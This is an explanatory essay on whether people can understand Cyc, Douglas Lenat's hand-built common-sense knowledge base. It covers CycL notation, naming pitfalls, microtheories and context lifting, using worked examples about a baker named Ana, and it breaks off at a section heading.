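# Cyc: can people understand a hand-built knowledge base with millions of assertions?

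## What Cyc is and what it means to understand it

Cyc (pronounced "sike", from "encyclopedia") is an artificial-intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. It aimed to give computers common sense by writing down facts such as that people have to be awake to eat, a dropped apple falls, and nobody can be in two places at once. Lenat's staff wrote statements like these in a logical language, and programs draw conclusions from them. Recent estimates put the number of statements between 25 and 30 million.

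Cyc's builders wanted both people and machines to be able to read its language. Anyone who learns the notation can pick a statement from the knowledge base and see roughly what it is about. In a neural network, by contrast, the individual numbers mean little to a reader. This makes Cyc a good case for studying whether people can understand a very large system when they can read every part of it.

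### A very small knowledge base

Suppose a computer has to work out whether Ana is awake. Somebody types in four statements: Ana is a baker, every baker is a person, a person has to be awake to eat, and Ana is eating. From these, the computer can derive that Ana is awake, even though nobody typed that in.

Each of the four statements is an *assertion*. Some assertions are facts about one thing (Ana is eating) and some are general rules (a person has to be awake to eat). All the assertions together make up the *knowledge base*. Deriving new statements from it is *inference*, and the programs that do this are the *inference engine*. The words in the assertions ("baker", "person", "eating") come from an *ontology*, an organised vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they relate. The rule about eating doesn't mention bakers, and it applies to Ana only because the ontology classifies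 bakers as people.

General assertions also save the people who build Cyc from writing many specific ones. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, gives the example of an assertion that all medical professionals need medical training, which covers nurses, doctors and paramedics. Another assertion, that pinching a conduit raises the pressure upstream and lowers it downstream, covers veins, oil pipes and a milkshake in a straw.

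### Why Lenat started

In the early 1980s the successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied a few hundred if-then rules from a specialist to a narrow job such as diagnosing infections. They did well within that job and badly just outside it, usually with no sign that the problem was beyond their scope. Such systems were called "brittle". In *CYC*, the paper that announced the project, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) traced this brittleness to what they called a "knowledge illusion".

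Suppose a doctor building an expert system types in this rule: if the doctor asks the patient "do you have X?" and the answer is yes, conclude that the patient has X. The rule looks fine to people because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are, but the program doesn't. To show what the program has to work with, Lenat and his co-authors replaced the names in the rule with codes: if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C). Nothing in that version indicates that a patient might lie or mishear the question.

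The remedy was to tie the rule's terms to general knowledge. The expert would tell Cyc that asking something in an interview is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating, and it involves remembering. The entry for communicating says that the listener has to understand the speaker and the speaker has to want to get the message across. The entry for remembering requires the memory to be accurate. Cyc would collect these conditions and negate each one, deriving six ways for the doctor's rule to fail from a handful of general entries, without anyone having to think of them in advance. For example, the patient might have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or misremembered, or the doctor might have misunderstood the reply.

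Lenat's second reason came from his own earlier programs. AM, his 1976 thesis project, rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers but stopped producing new ones once it had used up the roughly 250 rules of thumb it started with. Its successor, EURISKO, could invent new rules of thumb and helped Lenat win a tabletop spaceship-fleet tournament two years in a row, but it also ran out of new ideas. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, and that somebody would have to type that knowledge in.

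### From the encyclopedia to what it leaves out

Lenat and colleagues originally planned to take about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and encode them with great care. Then, between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people would add the other 30,000 or so by copying the most similar article already encoded and editing the differences. The entry for tigers, for example, would reuse most of the entry for lions.

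Lenat's team began with an encyclopedia article on coke, the fuel. They first encoded the article's description of coke as a hard, gray, porous, high-carbon residue of heating bituminous coal without air, useful for extracting metal from ore. Next they moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held, so that facts about industrial processes in general were not stored under smelting. The third step, which expanded the work, was to write down everything the article's author had assumed readers already knew. For example, half a piece of coke is still coke, using a fuel typically consumes it, and nobody turns coal into coke unless the result is worth more than what went into it. The team had not expected a paragraph about a fuel to require so much knowledge of economics and human motivation.

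They had expected this sort of regress to end quickly, and thought they would pick up most of common sense while encoding the 400 articles. Instead, encoding what the articles left unsaid became the main job, and ten years later the project had largely set the encyclopedia aside. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, described a knowledge base of assertions that no encyclopedia would print, because saying them to another adult would be confusing or insulting. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, and if you cut a lump of peanut butter in half you have two lumps of peanut butter, but if you cut a table in half you have no tables. Lenat described the new goal as automating "the white space in documents".

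Even these assertions are not true everywhere. Lenat pointed out that you can see the heart during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as *default-true*, meaning they hold unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and groups them into named contexts, or microtheories, each with its own assumptions. By then the team had also replaced the fill-in-the-blanks format of 1985 with a full logical language, CycL, because sentences like "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" were hard to express in the old format.

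### Forty years, briefly

Cyc was first funded by the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that a group of American technology companies set up in 1982 because they feared Japan would take over the computer market. Its members, which included Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, had money for long projects, and according to Stanford Magazine that drew Lenat to Austin, Texas, in 1984. Cyc left MCC a decade later and has belonged since January 1995 to Cycorp, a company that Lenat ran and that relied on government and commercial contracts.

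Cycorp let outsiders see parts of the system for a while. It released OpenCyc, a free subset, in 2002 and ResearchCyc, a fuller version for researchers, in 2006. It withdrew OpenCyc in 2017 and ResearchCyc a couple of years later. The company had turned to selling Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its makers finally considered it ready for commercial use. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* records that Lenat died on 31 August 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that by then most young AI researchers had never heard of Cyc.

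There is little public information on who owns and runs Cycorp in 2026. The company's website still offers Cyc for hospital operations and supply chains, and G2's *Cyc*, a software marketplace listing, describes using it to assign billing codes, contest insurers' refusals to pay and judge how long patients should stay. Neither page is dated. A venture named Noetic Machines, which is meant to combine Cyc's knowledge with a neural system from Neuramatix, has an unfinished website that still has blanks in square brackets for the founders' names and does not identify Cyc's owner.

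### How big, and at what cost

The 2025 figure in the table below comes from *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project. Liu compiled the numbers from decades of interviews, papers and press reports.

| Date | Assertions | Money and effort | Who supplied the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | about 1 million, using about 100,000 concepts | 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2001–02 | about 1.5 million | $60 million, 600 person-years | Assertions: press reports that Liu collected. Cost: Stanford Magazine |
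| 2017 | 24.5 million, using about 1.5 million concepts | 2,000 person-years | Reference works repeat these; the origin is unclear |
| Undated, still online | more than 25 million, using more than 1.5 million concepts | "hundreds of millions" of dollars | Cycorp |
| 2025 | about 30 million | $200 million, 2,000 person-years | Liu |

Nearly all of these numbers trace back to Lenat or the company, and outsiders have never had the full knowledge base to count for themselves. The sources also use "axiom", "rule" and "assertion" more or less interchangeably. The cost figures conflict too. Cycorp claims that $100 million went into Cyc in its first decade, while Stanford Magazine put the total at $60 million several years after that decade ended, though they may be counting different things. Cyc probably cost somewhere in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

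Liu reports an estimate from Cyc's builders that one rule takes about 80 minutes to write, including drawing out the knowledge, testing and debugging. At that rate, 30 million rules would take around 20,000 person-years, ten times the labour that has gone into the project. So most of the 30 million can't be rules written individually by hand. Many must be plain facts, which are quicker to enter, and some will have come in through Cycorp's tools for importing other people's ontologies. The hand-written core is therefore smaller than 30 million, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

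Lenat thought, with some reason, that the number of assertions was a misleading measure. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. One assertion that occupations are mostly separate, plus a thousand that place each occupation in the hierarchy, took the place of a million like "surgeons are rarely masons", so a smaller knowledge base can be better. But the smaller version never mentions surgeons and masons together, so a reader who wants to know what Cyc holds about them has to work it out from general statements filed elsewhere.

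### Four ways to understand a rule base

"Understanding" Cyc could mean four things, and a person can do one without the others. *Reading* is saying what an assertion means. *Prediction* is saying, before the programs run, what Cyc will conclude. *Tracing* is explaining afterwards why it reached that conclusion. *Change* is saying what will be different if somebody edits the knowledge base.

Go back to Ana. It is ten o'clock on a Tuesday, within the bakery's working hours. Ana works at the bakery, lives across town, and is ill. The knowledge base contains those facts and three rules:

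1. During working hours, people are at their place of work, unless there is a reason to think otherwise.
2. People who are ill are at home, unless there is a reason to think otherwise.
3. Nobody can be in two places at once.

Reading is no trouble at all. Any adult can say what the three rules mean.

A program with only this list to go on cannot settle whether Ana is at the bakery or at home. Rule 1 yields an argument for the bakery, Rule 2 yields an argument for home, and Rule 3 rules out having both. Cyc's developers can add an assertion that ranks one argument above another, but nobody has done so here. Most people will wrongly predict that the program will put Ana at home, because they assume a fourth rule that isn't on the list, which ranks illness above working hours.

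People do better at tracing. If the same person sees the two arguments side by side, with the facts and rules behind each, they can tell in a few seconds why the program got stuck.

Someone then deletes rule 3 because it seems too obvious to need stating, and expects nothing to happen. But rule 3 was the only thing that made the two arguments conflict, so without it the program concludes both that Ana is at the bakery and that she is at home. Even with only three rules, a person who could read every one of them perfectly well has failed the test of change.

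Both failures come from a version of the knowledge illusion of 1985. In the original, an expert read a rule and credited the machine with knowledge it lacked. Here a reader does the same with a whole set of rules, and the better the rules read, the easier the mistake is to make. A reader can find the gap in three rules by studying them, but reading 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would take one person about 40 working years. Those assertions also form some 450 trillion pairs. The overwhelming majority of these pairs are unrelated, but a reader can't tell which ones are related without help.

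Even if the parts of Cyc are readable, the whole may not be. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd gave a reason for doubt at the start, when they wrote that entries in the knowledge base are so interrelated that "they are nothing more than their set of interconnections". If that is right, a person who reads one entry by itself sees very little of it. They also foresaw that the people adding knowledge would find it harder to find their way around as the knowledge base grew. They considered this a problem of interface design and expected to keep it under control. They were already adding more powerful graphics and a helmet-mounted display, and in case that was not enough, they were considering menus of landmarks and fictional characters to act as guides.

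## How Cyc states a fact, and what a reader can tell from it

Ontologists, the trained staff who write Cyc's assertions, write them in the logical language CycL. Its grammar is small and its vocabulary is enormous. "Ana is a baker" looks like this:

`(#$isa #$Ana #$Baker)`

All three terms are *constants*, the vocabulary words of CycL, and the prefix #$ marks them as such. #$Ana stands for one particular person, so it names an individual. #$Baker stands for all the bakers there are, so it names a collection. #$isa places a member in a collection. To place one whole collection inside another, the ontologist uses #$genls, from "generalization":

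`(#$genls #$Baker #$Person)`

This means that every baker is a person, and from the two assertions Cyc can derive that Ana is a person. English uses "is a" for both membership and subset, so the two are easy to confuse. Someone who writes #$isa in the second assertion claims that the collection of all bakers is a person. A collection can sometimes be a member of another collection, though. In Cycorp's *Upper CYC Ontology flat-file* (1997), a public release of Cyc's most general concepts, #$AcademicProfessional is a subset of #$Professional and a member of #$OccupationType. It is a member of #$OccupationType rather than a subset because being an academic is an occupation, while an individual academic is not.

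#$isa and #$genls are *predicates*, constants that express a relation. An ontologist who creates a predicate has to specify how many things it relates and what kinds of things they may be. Cycorp's *Features of MELD* (1998), a tutorial on a close variant of CycL, gives the example of #$residesInDwelling, which relates an animal to a shelter. If somebody tries to enter that a potted plant resides in Karen's house, Cyc can reject the sentence as ill-formed, because a potted plant isn't an animal. *Functions* build new terms out of old ones. (#$FruitFn #$AppleTree) stands for all apples, and #$LiquidFn spares the ontologists from creating a separate constant for every liquid from hydrogen to lawrencium.

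General rules also need variables, which begin with a question mark, and words for "every" and "some", which in CycL are #$forAll and #$thereExists.

### Translating one rule

Suppose an ontologist wants Cyc to know that people keep their things at home. The 1998 tutorial contains a rule to that effect. Here it is with the variables renamed and the #$ prefixes left out:

```
(forAll ?PERSON (forAll ?THING (forAll ?HOME
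  (implies
    (and (owns ?PERSON ?THING)
         (residesAt ?PERSON ?HOME)
         (isa ?HOME House))
    (objectFoundInLocation ?THING ?HOME)))))
```

Translated back into English, the rule is that for any person, thing and home, if the person owns the thing and lives at the home, and the home is a house, then the thing is in the home. This is close to the original sentence, but the ontologist made several decisions in turning that sentence into a rule.

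1. How general to be. The tutorial starts with a rule about a man called Fred and then discards it, because a real knowledge base should have the rule for everybody.
2. What "home" means. Here it is a house that somebody lives at, so Cyc will conclude nothing about people who live on boats.
3. What "keep" means. In English it describes a habit. The rule turns it into a location, so it puts Ana's coat in her house even while she is out wearing it.
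4. What "their things" are. The ontologist chose ownership. But Ana may also own her house, in which case the rule places the house inside itself.
5. Who the rule is about. The variable ?PERSON looks like a restriction to people but it's only a label. The rule depends on whatever restrictions the ontologists have placed on #$owns and #$residesAt.
6. How firmly to assert it. This rule is default-true, but that setting is attached to the assertion and does not appear in the formula. Neither does the microtheory in which the ontologist files the rule.

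The rule also fails for people with two houses, because it places everything they own in both. Cycorp calls it "almost a good rule", which seems fair. People accept the English sentence because they make exceptions for the coat and the second house without being told to. Cyc's default-true setting allows such exceptions, but someone still has to add them.

Logical words can also mislead a reader who knows only their English meanings. In CycL, a statement with "implies" is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It doesn't mean that the first part brings about the second, as a reader might assume from English. The tutorial gives the example "if Richard Nixon is a country, then Doug Lenat is pastel mint green", which is true because Nixon is not a country.

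### Events as things

CycL makes "John gave Mary a book last August" harder than it looks. Most predicates take a fixed number of arguments, and none of the arguments are optional. A predicate for giver, recipient and gift would have no room for the date. One with a date would have no room for the place. Ontologists avoid this by treating the giving itself as a thing, with its own name (some of these constants are invented):

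```
(isa Giving01 GivingSomething)
(performedBy Giving01 John)
(recipient Giving01 Mary)
(objectActedOn Giving01 Book17)
(dateOfEvent Giving01 (MonthFn August (YearFn 2026)))
```

Anyone can now add where it happened, or why, with one more line, but no single line states that John gave Mary a book. If someone deletes the third line, the remaining four no longer record who received the book, and none of them looks wrong. The ontologist also had to work out which August "last August" was, since the assertion may still be in the knowledge base in ten years.

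*An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues at Cycorp, 2006) works through a real event, Martin Luther's burning of a papal bull on 10 December 1520. It represents this as three events: a social gathering attended by Luther and at least forty university students, a fire that took place during the gathering, and some unnamed act of Luther's that started the fire. It also distinguishes the bull from the paper copy that burned. If the fire were recorded as destroying the bull itself, Cyc would conclude that the work no longer existed.

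### From frames to logic

The 1985 version of Cyc could not have expressed much of this. It stored knowledge in frames, which work like paper forms. Ana's frame would have labelled blanks, called slots, for her occupation, employer and home town. A slot connects one thing to one value, which is enough for "Ana's employer is the bakery" but poorly suited to "Ana works at the bakery or the café", "nobody at the bakery lives nearby" or "the bakery is between the bank and the school".

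In the late 1980s Lenat's team moved to a language based on first-order logic, the standard formal treatment of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Ramanathan Guha did much of the early design. The team then extended the language so that assertions could be about predicates and about other assertions. This saves a lot of writing in a system that had nearly 15,000 predicates by 2006. For example, the predicate for "biological mother" needs a rule that nothing is its own biological mother, and many other predicates need the same kind of rule. The ontologists wrote the rule once, for a collection called #$IrreflexiveBinaryPredicate, and now they only have to add each new predicate that needs it to the collection.

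The move made Cyc slower, because searching for a proof takes longer than looking up a slot. Cycorp dealt with that partly by storing assertions in a different form from the one people write. According to Cycorp's *Glossary*, a program called the canonicalizer converts each sentence before storing it, so that sentences with the same logical content but different wording become identical. Another program converts them back for display, so the sentence a person reads in Cyc may not be the one its author typed.

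Readers also lost the ability to learn about Ana by looking at her frame. *The Cyc Knowledge Base*, Cycorp's own description, compares the newer system to a "sea of assertions", in which no assertion is more about one of its terms than another. The assertion that Ana works at the bakery is equally about Ana, the bakery and working. Cyc's browser can collect every assertion that mentions Ana, but the rule about eating from the earlier example, which shows that she is awake, doesn't mention her.

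Some of the compact vocabulary is hard going too. Here is how Matuszek and her co-authors wrote that at least forty students came to see the bull burn:

`(relationInstanceExistsMin BurningOfPapalBull attendees UniversityStudent 40)`

This one stands in for a longer formula containing "there exist at least". A newcomer might guess its meaning correctly, but guessing gets harder when the subject is less familiar.

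### What is left when the names go

The examples so far are readable largely because their constants have English names, but Cyc doesn't use those names when it reasons. Cycorp tells users that the names are "just scaffolding" and that the constant for green could as well be Verde or EMRG. According to Cycorp, a constant's meaning is all the sentences that involve it, taken together. Cyc gives each stored object a 128-bit number that stays the same whatever people call the object. The company also warns readers never to assume that they know what a constant stands for from its name. For example, #$Function might mean a mathematical function, what a kidney does, or somebody's role in a company.

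The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already called this danger "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). A programmer names a procedure UNDERSTAND and then believes, along with everyone who reads the program, that it understands something. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* lists GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as other names of this kind. McDermott advised programmers to call the procedure something like G0034 and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands something. Lenat and his co-authors did much the same to the doctor's rule in 1985.

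Cyc's own constants can take the same test. Three of the assertions below come from Matuszek and colleagues, and the fourth is obvious:

```
(isa biologicalMother IrreflexiveBinaryPredicate)
(arg1Isa biologicalMother Animal)
(arg2Isa biologicalMother FemaleAnimal)
(genls FemaleAnimal Animal)
```

They mean that nothing is its own mother, that only animals have mothers, that mothers are female animals, and that female animals are animals. Now replace the names, leaving only the logical vocabulary:

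```
(isa G1 IrreflexiveBinaryPredicate)
(arg1Isa G1 G2)
(arg2Isa G1 G3)
(genls G3 G2)
```

G1 could still be motherhood, but it could also be the relation between an employee and a manager, since managers are employees and nobody manages themselves. Cyc would draw the same conclusions either way.

Suppose the reader gets the names of the two collections back and so knows that G1 relates animals to female animals. G1 could still mean "mother", "sister", "daughter" or "was once bitten by". An ontologist can rule out the last three by adding that every animal has exactly one G1, but "maternal grandmother" still fits, because every animal has exactly one of those too. The ontologist could rule that out by adding that an animal's G1 gave birth to it, but "gave birth to" is another constant that needs assertions of its own.

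Cyc's defenders reasonably reply that nobody is supposed to stop at four assertions. Each new one rules out some wrong readings, and a constant with hundreds of well-chosen assertions may have only one sensible reading left. Matuszek and colleagues counted 2.2 million assertions and 250,000 terms, or about nine assertions per term. OpenCyc, the free subset, had between six and seven. An assertion usually mentions several terms, so on average a term appears in more assertions than these ratios suggest, but many of those mentions are of #$isa and #$genls. Some constants must be very precisely defined by their assertions, but for many others, a reader who ignored the name would have little more information than in the puzzle about mothers.

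### Comments, and what they leave out

In practice a reader doesn't have to solve such puzzles, because ontologists attach written comments to constants, and these are often good. #$AFewSecondsDuration covers anything from 2 to 30 seconds, which few people would guess. According to the comment on #$SocialGathering, people waiting for an elevator don't usually count, even though they share a purpose, because nobody expects them to talk to one another.

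Cyc draws its conclusions from the assertions, not from the English comments, so the two can disagree. In the 1997 release, the comment on #$AbradingSomething describes it as the collection of events in which scraping or similar friction gradually wears away the surface of an object. A glacier grinding down a rock clearly fits that description. But the ontologists placed #$AbradingSomething under #$VoluntaryBodyMovement, so if someone enters the glacier as an example, Cyc can conclude that it is voluntarily moving its body. The comment's own examples are Howard Hughes sanding an aeroplane and Lucy Ricardo filing her nails, so its author was probably thinking only of people.

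Even a correct comment may not mention everything that follows from using a constant. Matuszek and her co-authors classify Luther's burning of the papal bull as a #$SocialGathering, and elsewhere in the same paper they list an assertion that no social gathering is a #$ConflictEvent. It follows that the burning was not a conflict event. This conclusion may be harmless if #$ConflictEvent means something narrow, such as a battle, but a reader can't tell that from the name, and wouldn't know to ask without finding the second assertion.

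Some comments rely on understanding that Cyc lacks. Cycorp describes #$Agent as "very hard to define precisely" and suggests testing whether it sounds natural to credit the agent with the action. "Fred wrote an essay" passes, and "Fred's left hand wrote an essay" does not. This test helps a person a good deal, but a program cannot use it without being able to judge what sounds natural in English.

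The introduction to CycL also contains a few mistakes. It uses "attendee" for Luther's role at the bonfire and "attendees" for the students'. Readers pass over the difference, but in Cyc these are two unrelated constants, if the first exists at all. In another example, it defines #$catalyst as taking the reaction first and the substance second, then reverses them when explaining an assertion in English. These are mistakes in a paper, and Cyc's checks on argument types should catch the second if anyone typed it in. But experts make this sort of mistake when they know what a sentence is supposed to mean.

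### One symbol, two meanings

Type checks can't detect that a constant has been used with two different meanings if both meanings pass the checks. In a footnote to *Evaluating CYC*, Ernest Davis (2016) presumed that nearly all of Cyc's assertions are true, since people wrote them by hand. But he suspected that ontologists might use symbols inconsistently, so that one assertion is true on one reading of a symbol and another is true on a slightly different reading.

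The constant #$AdultAnimal shows how this could happen. According to its comment, it contains all animals old enough to bear offspring, including people. One ontologist, working on biology, might assert that any animal that has given birth is an #$AdultAnimal. Another, working on contracts, might assert that a person who is an #$AdultAnimal can sign a lease. Each assertion is reasonable on its own, but together they imply that a fifteen-year-old mother can sign a lease.

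Reading the two assertions separately won't reveal the problem, because readers will give "adult" whichever meaning makes each one true. Cycorp points out that each assertion, unlike an English sentence, has "one intended meaning", but two people writing assertions can intend different meanings by the same term. Davis thought only a very careful analysis could detect this kind of inconsistency. He had not done one and did not claim to have found an example, so nobody outside Cycorp knows how common it is.

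### Does the top of the ontology have to be right?

A mistake about a constant spreads further the more general the constant is. Cycorp divides its ontology into three layers. The lower layer is by far the largest and holds specialised knowledge, such as chemistry and facts about particular people and countries. The middle layer covers widely used knowledge, such as everyday events. The upper layer is the smallest and contains the very general concepts, such as #$Event and #$Agent, on which the others depend. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* (Forbus, 2019) recommends learning the upper layer to anyone who wants to understand knowledge representation more deeply. Forbus's group at Northwestern University built the OpenCyc ontology into its own knowledge base.

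Philosophers have long argued about the most general categories, but Lenat thought Cyc didn't need to wait for them to agree. In his view, an imperfect upper ontology only means that ontologists have to write more assertions. If they forget to create a collection of mammals, they can still state separately that dogs nurse their young, that whales do, and so on. This is tedious, but Cyc will reach the same conclusions about dogs and whales.

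In the 1997 release, for example, Cyc has no single spring quarter, because universities start and end their terms on different dates. According to the comment on #$AcademicQuarter, instances of that collection "must unfortunately be time intervals like StanfordSpringQuarter1991". A hundred universities with three quarters a year would need 3,000 such constants for a single decade, which a computer can easily store.

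The extra assertions that Lenat was willing to accept make the knowledge base harder for people to understand, even when each one is clear. A person can read one assertion about mammals in a few seconds and see that it covers bats. Given several thousand assertions about separate species, they have to search for bats and, if bats are missing, work out whether the ontologist left them out on purpose. To correct a mistake, they have to find every copy of it.

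His argument also works better for clumsy choices than for wrong ones. Adding the missing assertions fixes the mammal example, but Cyc's existing assertion about #$AbradingSomething leads to a false conclusion, and adding more assertions won't help until someone thinks of a counterexample such as a glacier.

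## How microtheories keep contradictory assertions apart

For its first five years, Cyc stored all its assertions as statements about a single world. This got harder as the knowledge base grew. For example, vampires don't exist, but they do in *Dracula*, and a store of common knowledge should have room for both statements. In 1989 Cyc passed 100,000 rules, and Lenat's team divided it into several hundred contexts, or microtheories (Lenat, 1998, *The Dimensions of Context-Space*). The assertions within a microtheory must be consistent with one another, but they can contradict assertions in other microtheories.

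### What a single contradiction does

People can hold contradictory beliefs for years without much harm. A program that reasons by classical logic can't, because one contradiction lets it prove any statement at all. Suppose the knowledge base contains the assertion that Ana is at the bakery and also the assertion that she is not. The program can then prove that the Moon is cheese:

1. Ana is at the bakery.
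2. Therefore Ana is at the bakery or the Moon is cheese. (An "or" statement is true whenever one half of it is.)
3. Ana is not at the bakery.
4. Therefore the Moon is cheese. (If one half of a true "or" statement is false, the other half must be true.)

Anyone who looks for their keys in the car because they aren't in the coat is using the rule in step 4. *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (Copeland 1997), a critique by a philosopher at the University of Canterbury, points out that logics that block this result usually also lose either that rule or the ability to get from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C".

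Cyc aims for *local consistency*, meaning consistency within each microtheory, rather than global consistency, which would require removing every contradiction from the whole knowledge base. Kahlert and Sullivan, in *Microtheories*, an undated paper whose first author worked at Cycorp, thought Cyc could not expect to achieve global consistency with millions of facts about common sense. Some contradictions are also worth keeping. The hero Sigurd dies in a forest in one Old Norse poem, in a hall in another and in bed in a third. Encoding the poems accurately therefore requires three incompatible assertions.

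### How a microtheory works

A microtheory is itself a constant, like #$Ana or #$Baker. According to Cycorp's glossary entry *Microtheory*, each assertion is in exactly one microtheory. Two microtheories can contain the same sentence, but as separate assertions, so deleting one leaves the other in place.

The operator #$ist, short for "is true in", connects a sentence to a microtheory. For example, `(ist RotaMt (at Ana Bakery))` means that Ana is at the bakery according to #$RotaMt, which might hold the bakery's staff rota. John McCarthy, an AI pioneer who had proposed logical contexts as a way to make programs less narrow, used the same operator. One of his examples is the sentence that he is at Stanford, which can mean that he is regularly there or that he is physically there at a certain moment, depending on the context.

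Contexts also make assertions shorter. *Notes on contexts (for CYC)* (McCarthy, 1990) gives the example of stacked blocks. If one block is above a second, and the second is above a third, then the first is above the third. But blocks move, so without contexts the rule has to include the situation in every clause. Inside a context that describes a single situation, an ontologist can write just `transitive(above)`.

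The predicate #$genlMt makes one microtheory inherit from another. `(genlMt RotaMt PeopleMt)` means that everything in the general #$PeopleMt is also available in the more specific #$RotaMt, while #$PeopleMt inherits nothing from #$RotaMt. According to Kahlert and Sullivan, an ontologist can't block the inheritance of a single fact, so anyone who wants only half of a microtheory has to split it in two. A more specific assertion can override a conflicting default-true one, but it doesn't hide it. All other microtheories inherit from #$BaseKB, the most general one, so Lenat thought it should contain very little.

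The name #$genlMt is easy to confuse with #$genls, which places one collection inside another. In *Microtheories: genlMt vs. genls*, a mailing-list post from 2003, an outside user who had just cleared up this confusion tried to help others avoid it. But the post mistakenly uses #$genls to put #$BaseKB under the collection of broad microtheories. The right predicate is #$isa, because #$BaseKB is a single microtheory rather than a collection.

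### One question, four answers

Suppose Ana's employer has four microtheories:

- #$PeopleMt holds general knowledge, including the rule that nobody can be in two places at once.
- #$RotaMt holds the fact that Ana is on Tuesday's morning shift and the rule that people on a shift are at the bakery.
- #$DoctorMt holds the fact that Ana is ill on Tuesday and the rule that people who are ill are at home.
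- #$PayrollMt holds the rules for sick pay.

The rules about shifts and illness are default-true. #$RotaMt and #$DoctorMt both inherit from #$PeopleMt, and #$PayrollMt inherits from #$RotaMt and #$DoctorMt. Suppose someone asks where Ana is at 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

| Where they ask | What Cyc can use | Answer | What a reader must know to foresee it |
|---|---|---|---|
| #$PeopleMt | #$PeopleMt only | None | Cyc doesn't look in more specific microtheories |
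| #$RotaMt | #$RotaMt and #$PeopleMt | At the bakery | #$DoctorMt is out of sight |
| #$DoctorMt | #$DoctorMt and #$PeopleMt | At home | #$RotaMt is out of sight |
| #$PayrollMt | All four | Two conflicting arguments | #$PayrollMt inherits from both #$RotaMt and #$DoctorMt |

A person can predict #$RotaMt's answer by reading that microtheory. #$PayrollMt contains nothing about Ana, so its answer depends on two #$genlMt assertions and the contents of the microtheories they link to. Because the rules are default-true, Cyc can weigh the two arguments, though it may have no grounds to prefer one. If the ontologist had entered Ana's two locations as firm facts, #$PayrollMt would be inconsistent, even though #$RotaMt and #$DoctorMt would each be consistent.

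The effects of a change are harder to predict. If a manager makes #$RotaMt inherit from #$DoctorMt so that the rota takes account of illness, anyone who asks in #$RotaMt now gets the conflict as well, although nobody has changed an assertion about Ana. If somebody instead moves the fact that Ana is on the morning shift to a new microtheory for staff records, and #$RotaMt doesn't inherit from it, a query in #$RotaMt no longer gets an answer, even though the fact and the rule are both still in Cyc and still true. Lenat listed this as a recurring problem. One ontologist asserts "if P then Q" in one context, another asserts P in a second, and Cyc fails to conclude Q in a third because it can't bring both assertions into that context.

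Keeping the microtheories separate is also useful. With #$ist, the manager can ask who is at the bakery according to #$RotaMt and at home according to #$DoctorMt, which is probably what the manager wanted to know. Cyc works out each half of the question in its own microtheory and returns Ana's name without a contradiction.

Kahlert and Sullivan encoded the two Christmas stories in the Bible this way. Mary and Joseph live in Bethlehem in their microtheory for Matthew and in Nazareth in the one for Luke. They then noticed that their assertions about Matthew were false, because an assertion in that microtheory holds for the whole period of the gospel, and in Matthew the family also lives in Egypt and later in Nazareth. They reprinted the assertions marked "WRONG" and showed how to limit a statement about where somebody lived to part of the story.

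Their example has another slip that they don't mention. They file Mary and Joseph's home under #$GospelOfLukeMt but the angel Gabriel's announcement under #$GospelAccordingToLukeMt. A human reader can see that both names refer to the same gospel, but in Cyc they are two microtheories. The example contains no link between them, so somebody who asks in #$GospelOfLukeMt who made the announcement gets no answer.

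### Lifting and Guha's thesis

Guha, one of CycL's designers, did most of the work of building contexts into Cyc. He wrote his 1991 Stanford thesis, *Contexts: A Formalization and Some Applications*, about them. McCarthy and Guha (1990) had discussed the ideas by email, including how one context might focus on a single event in another, such as Fred's graduation. McCarthy was doubtful about having different types of context and wanted "to get by with just contexts".

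In the resulting scheme, a context has assertions, which are its content, and assumptions, which are conditions that all its rules share. Using an assertion in another context is called *lifting*. If a context assumes A and contains P, and the new context doesn't assume A, then Cyc should lift P as "if A, then P". Lenat's example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members believed that a UFO was hiding behind the comet Hale-Bopp. In the context of the cult's beliefs, an ontologist can simply assert that the UFO is there. In a context for the editorial position of the *New York Times*, this becomes "if the cult's beliefs are right, the UFO is there".

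Lifting a rule into another context can also change how it must describe the people it covers. Lenat imagined a context for infantry combat in which people are male soldiers by default. A rule there that almost everyone over 30 has a wife is about male infantry soldiers, but a reader can't tell that from the word "everyone". In a military context that includes women, "almost everyone over 30" becomes "almost every man over 30". In a civilian context that still assumes people are male, it becomes "almost every infantry soldier over 30", and in a context with neither assumption it becomes "almost every male infantry soldier over 30".

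Lifting works only if somebody has written down the assumptions, and there are many. Lenat listed more than two dozen behind the rule "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella". For example, the rule assumes that the person has a free hand, isn't swimming and lives after the invention of the umbrella, and that the wind is weaker than a hurricane. Lenat compared the feeling of having found all the assumptions to a programmer's belief that the last bug is gone.

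By 1998 Lenat considered the scheme inadequate. Lifting took so much computing that Cyc allowed only trivial cases of it. Ontologists therefore gained little in the short term from writing out a context's assumptions, and they rarely did so. They also found it hard to decide where an assertion belonged, and Lenat wrote that placing one could take longer than composing it. When they placed assertions carelessly, Cyc gave wrong answers or failed to use assertions it already had, and somebody then had to trace the fault to a good assertion in the wrong microtheory. When they avoided the choice, they produced a few enormous microtheories, such as #$HumanActivitiesMt, which brought back the problem of keeping every assertion in a single context.

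### Twelve dimensions

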